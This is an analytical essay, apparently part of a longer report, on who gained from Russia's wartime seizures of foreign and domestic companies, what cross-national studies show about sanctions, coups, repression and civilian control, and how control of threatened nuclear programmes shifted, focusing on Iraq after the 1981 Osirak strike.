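Some buyers were established tycoons. According to The Geneva Observer's *Stealing Russia*, Vladimir Potanin, who made his fortune in the 1990s, paid €500 million for Rosbank, which he had once sold to Société Générale. The French bank wrote off €3.1 billion. The Russian treasury collected only about $3 billion in exit payments from all departing companies between 2022 and 2024.

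The Kyiv School of Economics estimates that departing foreign companies lost $167 billion in the first three years of the war. Russian buyers gained much less than that, because the figure includes exchange-rate losses and the fall in the value of the businesses themselves. A car plant, for example, is worth less to any owner without its foreign parts and designs. About half of the write-downs came in 2022, but the compulsory discount on sales began only that December, so the war, the sanctions and the companies' hurry to leave must explain most of the early losses.

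### From Danone to Kadyrov's circle

In April 2023 Putin signed a decree that let the state put foreign-owned companies under temporary managers, in response to the freezing of Russian assets abroad. In July he used it on the Russian businesses of the Danish brewer Carlsberg and the French dairy company Danone. Fortune's *Russia escalates war on seized western assets, transferring local Danone, Carlsberg units* (2023) reported that an ally of Putin took over Carlsberg's Russian business. The new director of Danone's was Yakub Zakriev, the agriculture minister of Chechnya and a nephew of its ruler, Ramzan Kadyrov.

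Danone had 12 factories in Russia, worth about €1 billion, and had been looking for a buyer since 2022. In March 2024 Putin ended state management of the business and approved its sale to a company called Vamin R. The parties valued the business at 40 billion roubles and applied a 56% discount, for a price of 17.6 billion. Of this, 7.7 billion was for debt, which the Russian business took on, and 9.9 billion was for the factories.

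Vamin R borrowed the 9.9 billion, then repaid the lender with a loan from the dairy business it had just bought, according to an investigation by the outlet Systema, which The New Times' *«Systems»: Danone's Billion-Dollar Business Was Given to Kadyrov's Circle for Free* (2025) summarises. The buyers had in effect paid Danone with the dairy business's own money. By the end of 2024 the sole owner was Ruslan Alisultanov, a former Chechen official who had worked under Zakriev. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that Danone put its loss at €1.2 billion.

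Money also left through the company's transport business, which had more than 400 vehicles. Its American partner withdrew soon after the takeover, and a man from Grozny, the Chechen capital, became its director and later its sole owner. In February 2025 he paid himself 400 million roubles in dividends.

Danone chose to leave Russia, since Western sanctions did not stop it from selling yoghurt there. The Kremlin then chose the manager of its Russian business and approved the buyer. Sanctions contributed mainly by letting Putin present the decree and the seizures as retaliation.

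Staying in Russia did not protect a company either. Since January 2025, the state has put the assets of more than 20 foreign companies, nearly all of them European, under temporary managers. Five more lost control of their assets in October 2026, and all five had kept operating in Russia throughout the war, according to Euronews' *Putin seizes five European firms in ongoing hostile asset crackdown* (2026).

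Managers of the seized companies have been sending money to the People's Front, a movement founded by Putin that buys drones and vehicles for the army. The former business of the paint maker AkzoNobel gave about 2 billion roubles, and that of the retailer Metro gave 1 billion. Meduza's *Russia is using seized foreign companies to funnel billions of rubles* (2026) lists six payments totalling 7.1 billion, or about 0.04% of what Russia expected to spend on the war that year. The managers probably gain more from showing their loyalty than the army gains from the money.

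### Russian owners taken to court

Most of the Russian companies changed hands through lawsuits. Prosecutors ask a court to transfer a company to the state, arguing, for example, that its owner bought it illegally in the 1990s, broke anti-corruption rules as an official or holds a foreign residence permit. The FSB, Russia's main domestic security service, supplies information about foreign ties and alleged corruption. One court took eight days to transfer a gold-mining company. In May 2025 the Constitutional Court ruled that the time limit for challenging an old privatisation starts when prosecutors discover a violation, which in practice removes the limit.

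The law firm NSP and Cedar, an independent research centre, have tried to add up the seizures.

| Who counted | What | Period | Trillion roubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSP | Assets seized | February 2022–June 2025 | 3.9 |
| NSP | Assets seized | All of 2025 | 3.1 |
| NSP | Assets seized | January–August 2026 | 0.98 |
| Cedar | Assets claimed by prosecutors | Early 2022–late 2025 | 4.99 |

The annual figures come from The Moscow Times' *Власти изъяли у собственников и национализировали компании еще на триллион рублей* (2026), and Cedar's come from Burkhardt, Richter and colleagues' *From original sin to war expropriation*. The value of seizures had halved compared with the first eight months of 2025. A partner at NSP said this was because the state had already taken many of the large companies. Seizures still made up 40% of the value of all mergers and acquisitions in Russia in 2026, up from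 7% in 2024, according to NV's *No one is safe* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report.

These totals depend heavily on how the companies are valued. OSW values Domodedovo, one of Moscow's airports, at $12.5 billion, or about a trillion roubles. FakeOff's *Who Will Own Russia After War* (2026) reports that a subsidiary of a rival airport, Sheremetyevo, bought it for 66 billion roubles in January 2026. The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026) describes the 550 billion roubles in assets taken from the farming billionaire Vadim Moshkovich as apparently the largest seizure of the recent wave, which can't be right if Domodedovo was worth a trillion. The buyer may have paid less than the airport was worth, but a trillion roubles still looks like far too high a valuation.

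Cedar found that more than 90% of the assets the state passed on went to state corporations and Putin's circle. The corporations include Rostec, which controls about 70% of the defence industry, and the nuclear company Rosatom. IStories (2025) traced the chemical company Metafrax to a firm close to Arkady and Boris Rotenberg, tycoons who have known Putin since their youth. Management of Makfa, Russia's largest pasta maker, passed to an affiliate of Rosselkhozbank, a state-owned agricultural bank that IStories describes as the domain of the Patrushev family.

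Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Members of Putin's inner circle routinely handed control* (2026) examined who ran the 50 largest seized companies still to be sold. Structures associated with Arkady Rotenberg controlled at least 11, and three more had directors from his other businesses. People linked to Dmitry Patrushev, a deputy prime minister and the son of former FSB head Nikolai Patrushev, ran another ten.

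The treasury got little from the sales. Privatisation brought in 130 billion roubles in 2024, up from 1 billion in 2022 but still less than 0.4% of federal revenue. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that a newer law may change this by requiring state corporations to pay the budget half the market value of the companies they receive. The economist Yevgeny Nadorshin told the paper that the government was speeding up seizures to fill budget gaps caused by sanctions and a slowing economy.

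Sanctions did not start the lawsuits, however. Burkhardt and colleagues date the start of the redistribution to 2021, the year before the invasion, and Putin had been taking companies from disloyal tycoons since his first years in power. The war made it easier to silence the owners, and both the war and the sanctions made the government more eager for money. Some of the pressure also comes from lower-level officials. Leibniz IOS's *From Original Sin to War Expropriation* (2026), a summary of the Cedar report, mentions ambitious bureaucrats and regional power struggles. A prosecutor who wants a promotion has a reason to file more lawsuits with or without sanctions.

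### Insiders who lost

Many of the people who lost companies had been loyal. Moshkovich was at the Kremlin with Putin on the day of the invasion, and by late 2026 he faced up to 15 years in prison. Konstantin Strukov, who owned the gold-mining company, had received a state medal from Putin. Twelve percent of the billionaires on the Forbes Russia lists for 2021 to 2023 had assets seized, faced an attempted seizure or were forced to sell.

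Only five defendants kept their property, according to Cedar's figures in bne IntelliNews' *Nationalisation hits 10% of Russian billionaires* (2026). One of them, Andrey Melnichenko, settled by giving an undisclosed sum to charity. Powerful companies can also fail to get the property they want. Rostec wanted a machine-tool plant in Ivanovo that a court had taken from its owners in March 2024, but the owners won on appeal. OSW suspects that other members of the elite had grown tired of Rostec's expansion.

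"Regime insiders" is therefore too broad a term for the winners. A small group around Putin received companies, while a larger group of rich and loyal businessmen became less secure. The small group gained relative to other Russian business owners, but it is harder to say whether its members are richer than they would have been without the war and sanctions, because several also lost property and business abroad.

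### Imports and tankers

Sanctions more clearly caused the rerouting of trade. Russia lost much of its direct supply of Western goods and regained part of it through neighbouring countries. *Shadow Economies* (Vladimirov and Kostova, 2025) reports that annual trade between Russia and Armenia rose from about $2.5 billion before the invasion to $12 billion in 2024. These figures measure turnover in both directions, not middlemen's profits. As an illustration, if middlemen kept an assumed 10% of the extra $9.5 billion, they would share $950 million a year, and many of them would be Armenian.

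Inside Russia, much of the business went to private importers. In 2022 the government legalised "parallel imports", so anyone could import many foreign brands without the brand owner's consent. OSW credits private entrepreneurs with much of Russia's early adaptation to sanctions, because the state mostly left them alone. Importers of phones or car parts did not need access to a dock controlled by a general, and competition between them kept margins down. Military components require more secrecy, so the intelligence services are probably more involved in that trade.

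Oil is more profitable and harder to trace. From December 2022, the G7 countries let their shipping and insurance companies handle Russian oil only if it sold at or below a price cap, initially $60 a barrel. Russian sellers turned to old tankers with hidden owners, and some also manipulated the paperwork. In a hypothetical case, an Indian refinery pays $75 a barrel. The papers list $60 for the oil and $15 for shipping, but shipping really costs $6. The remaining $9 goes to whoever owns the ship or the trading company.

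If an outsider owns the trading company, a new middleman has earned $9 a barrel, but if the Russian oil company secretly owns it, the oil company has only moved its own profit abroad. Shell companies make it very hard to tell who the owner is. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tougher sanctions, describes networks that combine state-owned and private firms (FDD 2025). There is no reliable figure for the middlemen's profits or for the share that reaches security officials. The treasury still collects much of the oil money through taxes, which are based on a published benchmark price, not the invoice price.

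### Agencies and their officers

The companies Russia seized went mainly to state corporations, tycoons and officials' relatives. The FSB as an institution does not own them, and Russia's security services did not acquire a company like Khatam al-Anbiya, which took over gas projects in Iran when Western companies left.

The FSB gained some authority, because almost any owner can now lose a company over information in its files. But individual officers may have lost some of their influence over business. Russian businessmen have long relied on protectors in the FSB or the ruling elite, an arrangement known as *krysha* ("roof"). OSW thinks most of the dispossessed owners must have had such protection, which failed against the prosecutors. The prosecutors aren't safe either. The Moscow Times' *Prosecutor General Ousts Official Overseeing Wartime Corporate Asset Seizures* (2026) reports that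 in July 2026 the prosecutor general dismissed the official who had led the seizures.

The armed forces gained a great deal of public money, and the budget for 2027 to 2029 raises military spending to its highest level since the Soviet era while cutting most civilian programmes. The obvious cause is the war, since the government needed soldiers and shells whether or not the West imposed sanctions. Even as military spending grew, not all the officials who managed it were safe from prosecution. The FSB detained deputy defence minister Timur Ivanov in 2024, and a court later sentenced him to 13 years for embezzlement.

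A few people with security backgrounds or connections did very well. Sergei Chemezov, the head of Rostec, knew Putin when both worked for the KGB in East Germany. The boxing official Umar Kremlev is the new owner of Rolf, a large car dealership. FakeOff cites an investigation by the outlet Proekt, which alleges that the head of Putin's bodyguard service lobbied for the seizure of Rolf and for Kremlev to receive it. If that is true, a serving officer used his access to Putin to help an associate, but his agency did not get the dealership.

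Civilians continued to run economic policy. When Putin formed a new government in May 2024, he kept Mikhail Mishustin as prime minister and Anton Siluanov as finance minister, and made an economist, Andrei Belousov, defence minister. Elvira Nabiullina, who had run the central bank since 2013, also stayed. These officials did not control the war or decide who received the seized companies, but they could refuse powerful men. In October 2024 Chemezov complained publicly that high interest rates would bankrupt Russian manufacturers. Later that month, the central bank raised its rate from 19% to 21%.

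## What comparisons across many countries show about sanctions, threats and civilian control

Russia's civilian ministers stayed in charge of economic policy under sanctions, while Iran's president could not choose his own intelligence minister. Single cases like these cannot show which outcome is more common or how much sanctions contributed to either, so political scientists have compared many countries year by year to see whether those under sanctions change differently from the others.

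Kiyani, Liou and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Economic Sanctions and Civil–Military Relations in Target Countries*. They studied civilian control, the degree to which civilian leaders, elected or not, decide policy rather than military officers. Earlier researchers had written much about how military threats affect civilian control but hardly anything about how sanctions do. Kiyani and colleagues found that sanctions are associated with weaker civilian control but play only a limited role in coup attempts.

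### How officers can gain without a coup

Kiyani and colleagues explain both results as the outcome of a bargain between the government and the army. Sanctions strengthen the army's position in that bargain, so officers gain more say in political decisions. The ruler has less money but still tries to meet as many of their demands as possible, and officers who are getting much of what they want have little reason to risk a coup.

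Langer (2024), in *Western Sanctions and Coups d'État*, gives a formula that helps to show how this could work. Officers attempt a coup if they expect more from it than they have now:

pB + (1 − p)C > U

p is the chance that the coup succeeds, B is what the officers gain if it does, C is what happens to them if it fails, and U is what they get from the present government.

Suppose a successful coup is worth 100 to the officers (B), a failed one is worth −50 (C), and the chance of success (p) is 0.4. A coup is then worth 40 − 30 = 10. The ruler gives the officers salaries and contracts worth 15, so they stay loyal. Sanctions then weaken the government, and p rises to 0.5. A coup is now worth 50 − 25 = 25, but the ruler can afford only 12 in salaries and contracts. The ruler can make up the other 13 by giving the officers authority that costs the treasury nothing, such as a seat on the council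 that sets policy or a veto over appointments.

In this invented example, the officers end up with less money but more power, without a coup. Neither coup statistics nor the military budget would show the change.

### Coups from 1972 to 2013

Langer tested the link between sanctions and coups in 156 countries. The data include 183 coup attempts, 86 of them successful, and a country had about a 3.5% chance of an attempt in an average year. Only a handful happened under UN sanctions, too few to study, so Langer concentrated on sanctions by the United States and European Union countries.

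In a simple version of Langer's model, Western sanctions raised the chance of a coup the following year by 2 percentage points. Once Langer controlled for democracy, human rights and armed conflict, the effect shrank to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. That agrees with Kiyani and colleagues. But after 1991 the effect was 1.7 points even with all the political controls, and 3.6 points when Langer excluded democracies.

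Langer argues that the true effect lies between the estimates with and without political controls. The controls describe the year after the sanctions, so if sanctions led to a crackdown that provoked a coup, including the controls would hide part of the sanctions' effect. But if the crackdown came first and led to both the sanctions and the coup, leaving the controls out would attribute to sanctions a coup they did not cause.

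Coups were no more common than usual in the three years before Western sanctions, which suggests that the countries were not already heading towards one. After the sanctions, the risk of a coup was at first 4.2 points higher than usual. The increase shrank by about 0.7 points a year, so it would be gone after six years.

Still, foreign governments often impose sanctions in response to a coup, and one coup makes another more likely. Langer controls for the time since the last coup, but that may not capture all the instability in a country with a new junta. Over the whole period, the link between sanctions and successful coups disappears when Langer leaves out sanctions meant to promote democracy, which are the kind that tend to follow a coup.

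### More repression

A ruler who fears unrest can also turn to the police. Wood (2008), in *A Hand upon the Throat of the Nation*, followed 157 countries from 1976 to 2001, using a five-point scale of torture, political killings, disappearances and political imprisonment, with 5 the worst. For countries at level 4, Wood estimated the chance of reaching level 5 in the next year.

| Sanctions | Imposed by the United States | Imposed by the UN |
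|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Mild (aid cuts, or a UN arms embargo) | 7% | 9% |
| Moderate (some trade or finance) | 10% | 16% |
| Comprehensive | 14% | 25% |

These countries also became less likely to improve. Without sanctions, a country at level 4 had a 53% chance of moving down a level in the next year. The chance was 35% under comprehensive American sanctions and 24% under comprehensive UN sanctions.

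The figures in the UN column have two weaknesses. First, they assume that each step up in severity has the same effect. When Wood estimated the steps separately, arms embargoes had no clear effect on repression, perhaps because they also deprive the police of equipment. Second, the figure for comprehensive sanctions depends on very few countries. Wood's examples are Rhodesia, Yugoslavia and Iraq, which were all at war for part of the time they were under sanctions. Wood controls for civil war, but with so few cases it is very hard to separate the effects of sanctions from those of the fighting.

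Wood thinks sanctioned rulers become more violent because they have less money to keep supporters loyal and because their opponents are more willing to protest. The data support the second reason better. Protests, riots and strikes increased in the year after sanctions, especially UN sanctions, and repression increased with them. The evidence for the first reason is indirect, because Wood had to use economic growth as a stand-in for the money available to pay supporters. It is also mixed, since faster growth went with less repression in Wood's main model but had no clear effect in a second model that estimated repression, protests, growth and sanctions together.

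More repression gives the security services more work, but not necessarily more power. In 2000, ten years into the embargo on Iraq, Saddam Hussein executed dozens of senior Republican Guard officers. A secret policeman in such a country may have more control over the public than before but also be in more danger from the ruler.

Other studies have reached conclusions similar to Wood's. Peksen and Drury (2009), in *Economic Sanctions and Political Repression*, found that continued sanctions reduce political freedoms. They argue that sanctions give a regime both more capacity for coercion and more reason to use it. Peksen (2017), in *How do target leaders survive economic sanctions?*, found that governments under sanctions violate private property rights more often, regardless of the type of regime or whether one country or several imposed the sanctions. Peksen sees this as a way for governments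 to hold out against foreign pressure. The result fits the seizures in Russia, but it does not show whether officers, tycoons or the treasury usually end up with the property.

Early and Peksen studied the years 1971 to 2005 and found that sanctions also enlarge shadow economies. A shadow economy includes street traders and unregistered workers as well as smugglers with friends in the police, so a larger one may not benefit the regime's insiders.

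### Why sanctioned countries would look worse anyway

Governments tend to sanction countries that are already violent, repressive or in crisis, and many of those countries would have got worse even without outside pressure.

Suppose there are 200 countries, 50 of them in crisis. Each year 40% of the countries in crisis become more repressive, compared with 10% of the others. Sanctions have no effect on repression, but they fall on 40 of the countries in crisis and 10 of the others. Repression then increases in 17 of the 50 sanctioned countries, or 34%, and in 18 of the 150 unsanctioned ones, or 12%. A researcher who ignored the crises would conclude that sanctions nearly tripled the risk.

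*Precision‐Guided or Blunt?* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2016) includes data on 235 cases of a country spending a year under American sanctions. In 113 of them (48%), the United States justified the sanctions by the target's human rights record. Sanctioned countries also had much worse human rights records on average than other countries.

The usual remedy is to compare countries that are similar in wealth, democracy, past repression and so on, but this accounts only for measured differences. For example, if a president has just learned of a plot in the army, no database will record it, but foreign diplomats may hear of it, and the arrests will follow either way.

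Gutmann and colleagues therefore estimated two equations together. The first explains the human rights record, y, and the second explains which countries come under sanctions:

y = xβ + δS + ε

S = 1 if zγ + u > 0, and otherwise S = 0

S indicates whether a country is under American sanctions, δ is the effect of sanctions, and x and z are the country's measured characteristics. The terms ε and u represent unmeasured factors. If unmeasured factors that damage human rights also attract sanctions, ε and u will tend to move in opposite directions, and the model can estimate this correlation and remove its influence from δ.

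The model needs variables that make sanctions more or less likely without directly affecting human rights. Gutmann and colleagues used a country's distance from Washington, its genetic distance from the United States (a rough measure of historical barriers to trade and migration), and how much its votes in the UN General Assembly differ from those of the United States.

After this correction, they found no evidence that American sanctions damaged economic rights or increased torture, killings and similar abuses. Women's rights improved, but political and civil rights, such as free speech, free assembly and fair elections, still got worse.

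Peksen and Drury's finding on political freedoms therefore holds up better than the findings on violence and property. But Gutmann and colleagues have not refuted the other studies. They looked only at sanctions in which the United States took part, while Wood found the strongest effects for UN sanctions. Wood also reports in a footnote that sanctions still increased repression in a model that accounted for the choice of targets. The index of economic rights gives more weight to regulation and freedom to trade than to the protection of property, so a government could seize many companies without changing the index much.

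The correction also has weaknesses. A country's distance from Washington never changes, so it can help explain which countries the United States sanctions but not when. UN votes can change over time, but a government may start voting against the United States because it is becoming more repressive, which would make votes a poor tool for separating cause from effect.

Gutmann and colleagues' study deals most thoroughly with which countries come under sanctions, and Langer's check on the years before sanctions is the better evidence on timing. Neither measures who makes decisions inside a government. Kiyani and colleagues set out to study that, where the risk of confusing cause and effect is particularly great. In July 2023, for example, officers overthrew Niger's elected president, and neighbouring states then closed their borders and froze the country's assets. Niger had both sanctions and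 very little civilian control that year, but it lost civilian control before the sanctions began. A few dozen such cases could produce much of the association between sanctions and weak civilian control, even if sanctions never strengthened the military.

### Which rulers pay their soldiers

Averages across all countries also hide differences between kinds of dictatorship. Researchers usually divide dictatorships into those run by a party, those run by the armed forces as an institution, and personalist regimes, in which one ruler dominates both the party and the army, as Saddam did.

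*Authoritarian Responses to Foreign Pressure* (Escribà-Folch 2009) compares how single-party, military and personalist regimes responded to sanctions, using data on public spending from 1970 to 2000 and on repression from 1976 to 2001. Single-party regimes spent more on subsidies and transfers, which reach large groups of people, especially in cities. Military regimes spent more on goods and services, a category that includes weapons and soldiers' pay. Personalist rulers cut every kind of spending and increased repression much more than the others did.

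Escribà-Folch explains this by arguing that rulers who still have money spend it on the groups that keep them in power, while those who have run short rely on force. If that is right, sanctions bring soldiers more money mainly where soldiers already rule. The evidence is indirect, though, because "goods and services" also covers civilian purchases.

Military budgets seem to shrink overall under sanctions. Zeng and Dür, in *Shock and Awe*, cite earlier studies that found this, including Farzanegan's on Iran, but note that those studies left open whether the military's share of spending also fell. Zeng and Dür argue that this share may rise in the short run, partly because a government that protects its army's budget shows that it means to hold out.

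Several findings count against the idea that sanctions protect the regimes they target. Marinov found in 2005 that sanctions make leaders more likely to lose office, and in 2010 Escribà-Folch and Wright found the same for autocrats, most of all personalist rulers, because they depend on money from abroad to pay a small circle of supporters. Party and military regimes have organisations that can share out the losses and watch for disloyalty. *Economic sanctions and political stability and violence in target countries*, Peksen's 2021 review of this research, concludes that sanctions threaten elected leaders and personalist dictators but have no clear effect on the survival of other autocracies.

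The same division appears in how often governments give in to sanctions. Peksen (2019), in *Autocracies and Economic Sanctions*, used models that account for how targets are chosen and found that single-party and military regimes were less likely than democracies to give in. Personalist regimes gave in about as often as democracies.

Langer reports that personalist regimes are also the most exposed to coups under sanctions, but the evidence for this is weak. For the period after 1991, leaving out personalist regimes reduces the estimated effect on coups from 1.7 points to 1.0, which is no longer clearly different from zero. Leaving out single-party regimes reduces it to 1.5 points, which is also not clearly different from zero. With so few coups in the data, such small differences could easily be due to chance.

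Security services can also gain when a ruler falls. Zimbabwe had been under American and European sanctions for about fifteen years when its army removed President Robert Mugabe in November 2017. The new president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, was a former security minister, and the general who had led the operation became vice-president. The immediate cause was a struggle over who would succeed Mugabe, and sanctions may have had little to do with it. But a study of how long leaders stay in power would count Mugabe as a ruler who fell under sanctions, even though the officers around him gained from his fall.

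Sanctions sometimes help protest movements instead. Liou, Murdie and Peksen (2023), in *Pressures From Home and Abroad*, found that nonviolent campaigns are more likely to succeed when the government is under sanctions, particularly if the sanctions are costly or several countries impose them. Wood found the largest increases in repression under the same conditions. The two results are compatible, since sanctions may bring more people into the streets and make the government more afraid of them, and a frightened government may either give in to protesters or repress them more violently.

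### Lasswell and Desch on foreign threats

A threat of attack gives officers a stronger claim to be heard than sanctions do, because fighting is their profession. Scholars have disagreed for decades about whether such a threat also gives them control.

In his 1941 essay "The Garrison State", the American political scientist Harold Lasswell described how constant danger could bring "specialists on violence" to power in modern countries, including democracies. Bombers had put whole populations within an enemy's reach, so governments would treat factories, schools and newspapers as part of the country's defences. Officers would have to learn engineering, management and propaganda to run them. Parliaments and elections might survive as ceremonies while people with military training took over the important decisions without a coup. Lasswell presented this as a possibility to watch for rather than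 a certainty.

Michael Desch argued nearly the opposite in *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999). In his view, a serious foreign threat brings experienced civilian leaders to power, unites them and gives them a reason to pay attention to defence. It also keeps the army busy preparing for war abroad, where officers and civilians usually agree about who the enemy is. An internal threat, such as a rebellion or a revolutionary movement, divides civilians and draws the army into politics. Desch used the combination of foreign and internal threats to predict how strong civilian control would be.

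| | Little threat at home | Serious threat at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious threat from abroad** | Strong | Poor |
| **Little threat from abroad** | Mixed | Weakest |

The armies of Brazil, Chile and Argentina illustrate the bottom right corner. In the 1960s and 1970s they faced little threat of foreign invasion, saw left-wing movements at home as their main enemy, and overthrew civilian governments.

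Part of the dispute arises because Desch and Lasswell measure different things. Desch asks who gets their way when civilians and officers disagree, while Lasswell was more concerned with how many questions become military ones. The United States in the early Cold War fits both accounts. The armed forces took a much larger share of the economy than they had in peacetime before 1940, and they influenced universities, industry and science. Yet President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 after he publicly opposed the government's strategy in Korea.

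Later research on coups mostly supports Desch. In a 2015 mathematical model by McMahon and Slantchev, officers who overthrow a government must then fight its foreign enemy themselves. In the coup formula, a stronger enemy lowers B, the value of success, and may also lower p, so officers stay loyal. But if the ruler and the officers disagree about how dangerous the enemy is, the ruler may misjudge what it takes to keep them loyal. In 2016 Piplani and Talmadge found that long wars between states made coups less likely.

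Langer's data partly support Desch. Over the whole period, armed conflict inside a country raised the chance of a coup by 3 percentage points, while conflict with another state had no clear effect. But the result for internal conflict comes from the Cold War years, when the effect was nearly 7 points, and it disappeared after 1991. The estimate for wars between states is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

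Coups are a poor test of Lasswell's argument, since the officers in his garrison state would not need one to gain power. Research on how states are organised gives his argument more support. Douglas Gibler argued in *The Territorial Peace* (2012) that countries whose neighbours threaten their land tend to build large armies and concentrate power at the centre, and that democracy usually takes hold only after the borders are settled. Civilians may keep control of that concentrated power, but if they lose it, fewer institutions are left to object.

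Threats, like sanctions, do not fall on countries at random. In 1982 Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands and Britain sent a fleet in response, so military rule led to the threat. Statistical studies can reduce this problem by focusing on threats a government did little to create, such as a long-standing rival across the border, but a rival's hostility also depends partly on what the government does.

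India and Pakistan show that a foreign threat alone does not determine whether an army takes power. Each has regarded the other as its main enemy since 1947, and they have fought several wars. Pakistan's army seized power in 1958, 1977 and 1999, while India's never has. Pakistan was smaller and had more to fear, which would fit Lasswell's argument. It also had weaker political parties and a rebellion in its eastern half, which would fit Desch's.

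Desch's scheme could also reconcile the research on threats with Kiyani and colleagues' finding about sanctions. Sanctions come from abroad, but Wood found that protests, riots and strikes increase after them. An embargo could therefore expose a government that was secure at home to the internal danger that draws officers into politics, without an invader to keep them at the border. A country under both sanctions and attack, as Iran was in 2026, would face serious threats both at home and from abroad if the hardship also brought unrest, and Desch would expect poor civilian control there.

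## Who took control of nuclear programmes that came under threat

Lasswell and Desch wrote about whole states, where it is hard to tell whether power has shifted towards officers and even harder to tell when. A nuclear programme is easier to follow because it has a staff, a budget and someone in charge.

Controlling a nuclear programme involves two jobs. One is security, which means protecting the sites, vetting the staff and investigating leaks. The other is deciding what the programme makes, how fast it works and who may use the result. The jobs can overlap, since an officer who can bar a scientist from a laboratory can also delay research. But a guard force can grow a great deal while the people it protects still make those decisions.

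| Programme | Threat | In charge before | In charge afterwards | Did the threat move control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Israeli air strike, 1981 | Civilian atomic commission | The same commission, then an arms ministry from 1987–88 | Only indirectly |
| Iran | Sabotage and killings, then air strikes | Civilian atomic agency | The same agency, with the Revolutionary Guards protecting it | Yes for security, not clearly for purpose |
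| United States | Fear of a German bomb | Civilian science office | Army, from 1942 | Partly |
| Soviet Union | American bomb, 1945 | Physicists, under Beria since 1944 | Beria's Special Committee | It enlarged a project he already had |
| India | Chinese and Pakistani bombs | Civilian atomic department | The same department | No |

### Iraq after the Osirak strike

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. The reactor belonged to the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body with little independence, since Saddam Hussein had been its president until 1979.

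Saddam already wanted a bomb, but Iraq had no staff or budget for building one before Israel attacked the Osirak reactor. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) describes the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). Drawing on several new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme. The attack also left Iraq without a reactor to make plutonium, forcing it to take the slower route of enriching uranium, which means concentrating the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs.

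Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, had been in prison since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. Saddam brought him back three months after Israel's strike on the Osiraq reactor, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. Albright's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997) reports that Jafar later told inspectors the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without the attack. He was not a neutral witness, because the programme had got him out of prison, and after 1991 it suited Iraq to blame Israel.

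There is some evidence of an earlier start. Iraqi scientists had been studying enrichment before the strike, and the defector Khidhir Hamza wrote in a memoir that Saddam ordered them to build a weapon as early as December 1979. But several people who knew Hamza's work, including Albright, came to think he exaggerated. Even if Saddam gave the order, nobody set up an organisation to carry it out until after the strike.

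Reiter writes that the programme then grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The staff figures are believable, because the Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, a volume of its final report, puts the staff of the new enrichment office at no more than several hundred in 1982, and the whole programme at several thousand by early 1991. The $10 billion is much harder to believe. Albright puts the cost of enrichment, the biggest part of the work, at more than $1 billion. Hibbs (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, a review of a book by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, gives $1 billion for the entire weapons effort.

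Much of the growth also came years after the strike. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq took serious steps towards a nuclear industry only near the end of its 1980–88 war with Iran. Braut-Hegghammer writes in *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016) that Saddam's commitment to the bomb "waxed and waned" even after the strike. The strike therefore better explains why the programme had a few hundred people in 1982 than why it had several thousand in 1991.

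At first the secret programme stayed in civilian hands. Jafar led the enrichment office, which was part of the atomic commission and took most of its staff from there. The bigger change was in secrecy. Reiter reports that the KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their buildings, and that international inspectors saw none of the new work. The enrichment office was nearly a year and a half old when *The Iraqi Nuclear Program*, a CIA assessment from June 1983, judged that the strike had been a significant setback but had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

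### How Hussein Kamel got the programme

Iraq's nuclear scientists managed their work mostly without interference for six years. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes how they lost that freedom. In 1985 they promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 they could see that they would miss the deadline, and when they could no longer deny the delays, they blamed another agency. That agency was headed by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, and Saddam put him in charge of the nuclear weapons programme.

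The handover took about a year and a half. In April 1987 Kamel set up a team to study what a weapon would require. That August one of the enrichment groups left the atomic commission and began reporting directly to him. Albright traces this partly to a quarrel between Jafar and the group's leader, who thought Jafar cared only about his own preferred technology. In November 1988 nearly all the rest moved to the Ministry of Industry and Military Industrialization, which Kamel ran. Jafar became a deputy minister and went on directing most of the scientific work.

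The strike led to this transfer only indirectly. It resulted in a secret programme, but Kamel took it over six or seven years later because the scientists had not produced results. The work was also changing. Iraq told inspectors that it formally decided to build nuclear weapons in 1988, the year most of the programme moved. Kamel's ministry also supervised Iraq's other weapons of mass destruction, so a bomb project would probably have ended up there whatever had prompted it.

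Iraq's regular officers gained little from the move. Kamel held the rank of general, but he owed his position to family ties, and the programme went from one group of Saddam's dependants to another.

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about whether the new management helped. Hibbs reports Hymans's view that the programme was slowly progressing until Kamel stifled it. Kamel abruptly switched from electromagnetic enrichment, which separates uranium with large magnets, to centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed. He also frightened the scientists with impossible deadlines. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the programme was starting to progress after the reorganisation, and that Iraq would most likely have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if Saddam hadn't invaded Kuwait.

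The details mostly support Braut-Hegghammer. Iraq began building a large electromagnetic plant in late 1987, after Kamel had become involved, and was still installing equipment there in 1991, so he cannot have dropped the method. His contacts with German arms suppliers brought in centrifuge designs and experts, and Albright considers their help the key to Iraq's progress with centrifuges. But Iraq had started from almost nothing, and when the programme ended in 1991 it had one centrifuge running on a test stand and had produced micrograms of enriched uranium. Saddam also did not get more honest reports from Kamel, his relative, than from his scientists. In the autumn of 1990 Kamel told him that Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb, which was untrue.

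### Who guards Iran's nuclear sites

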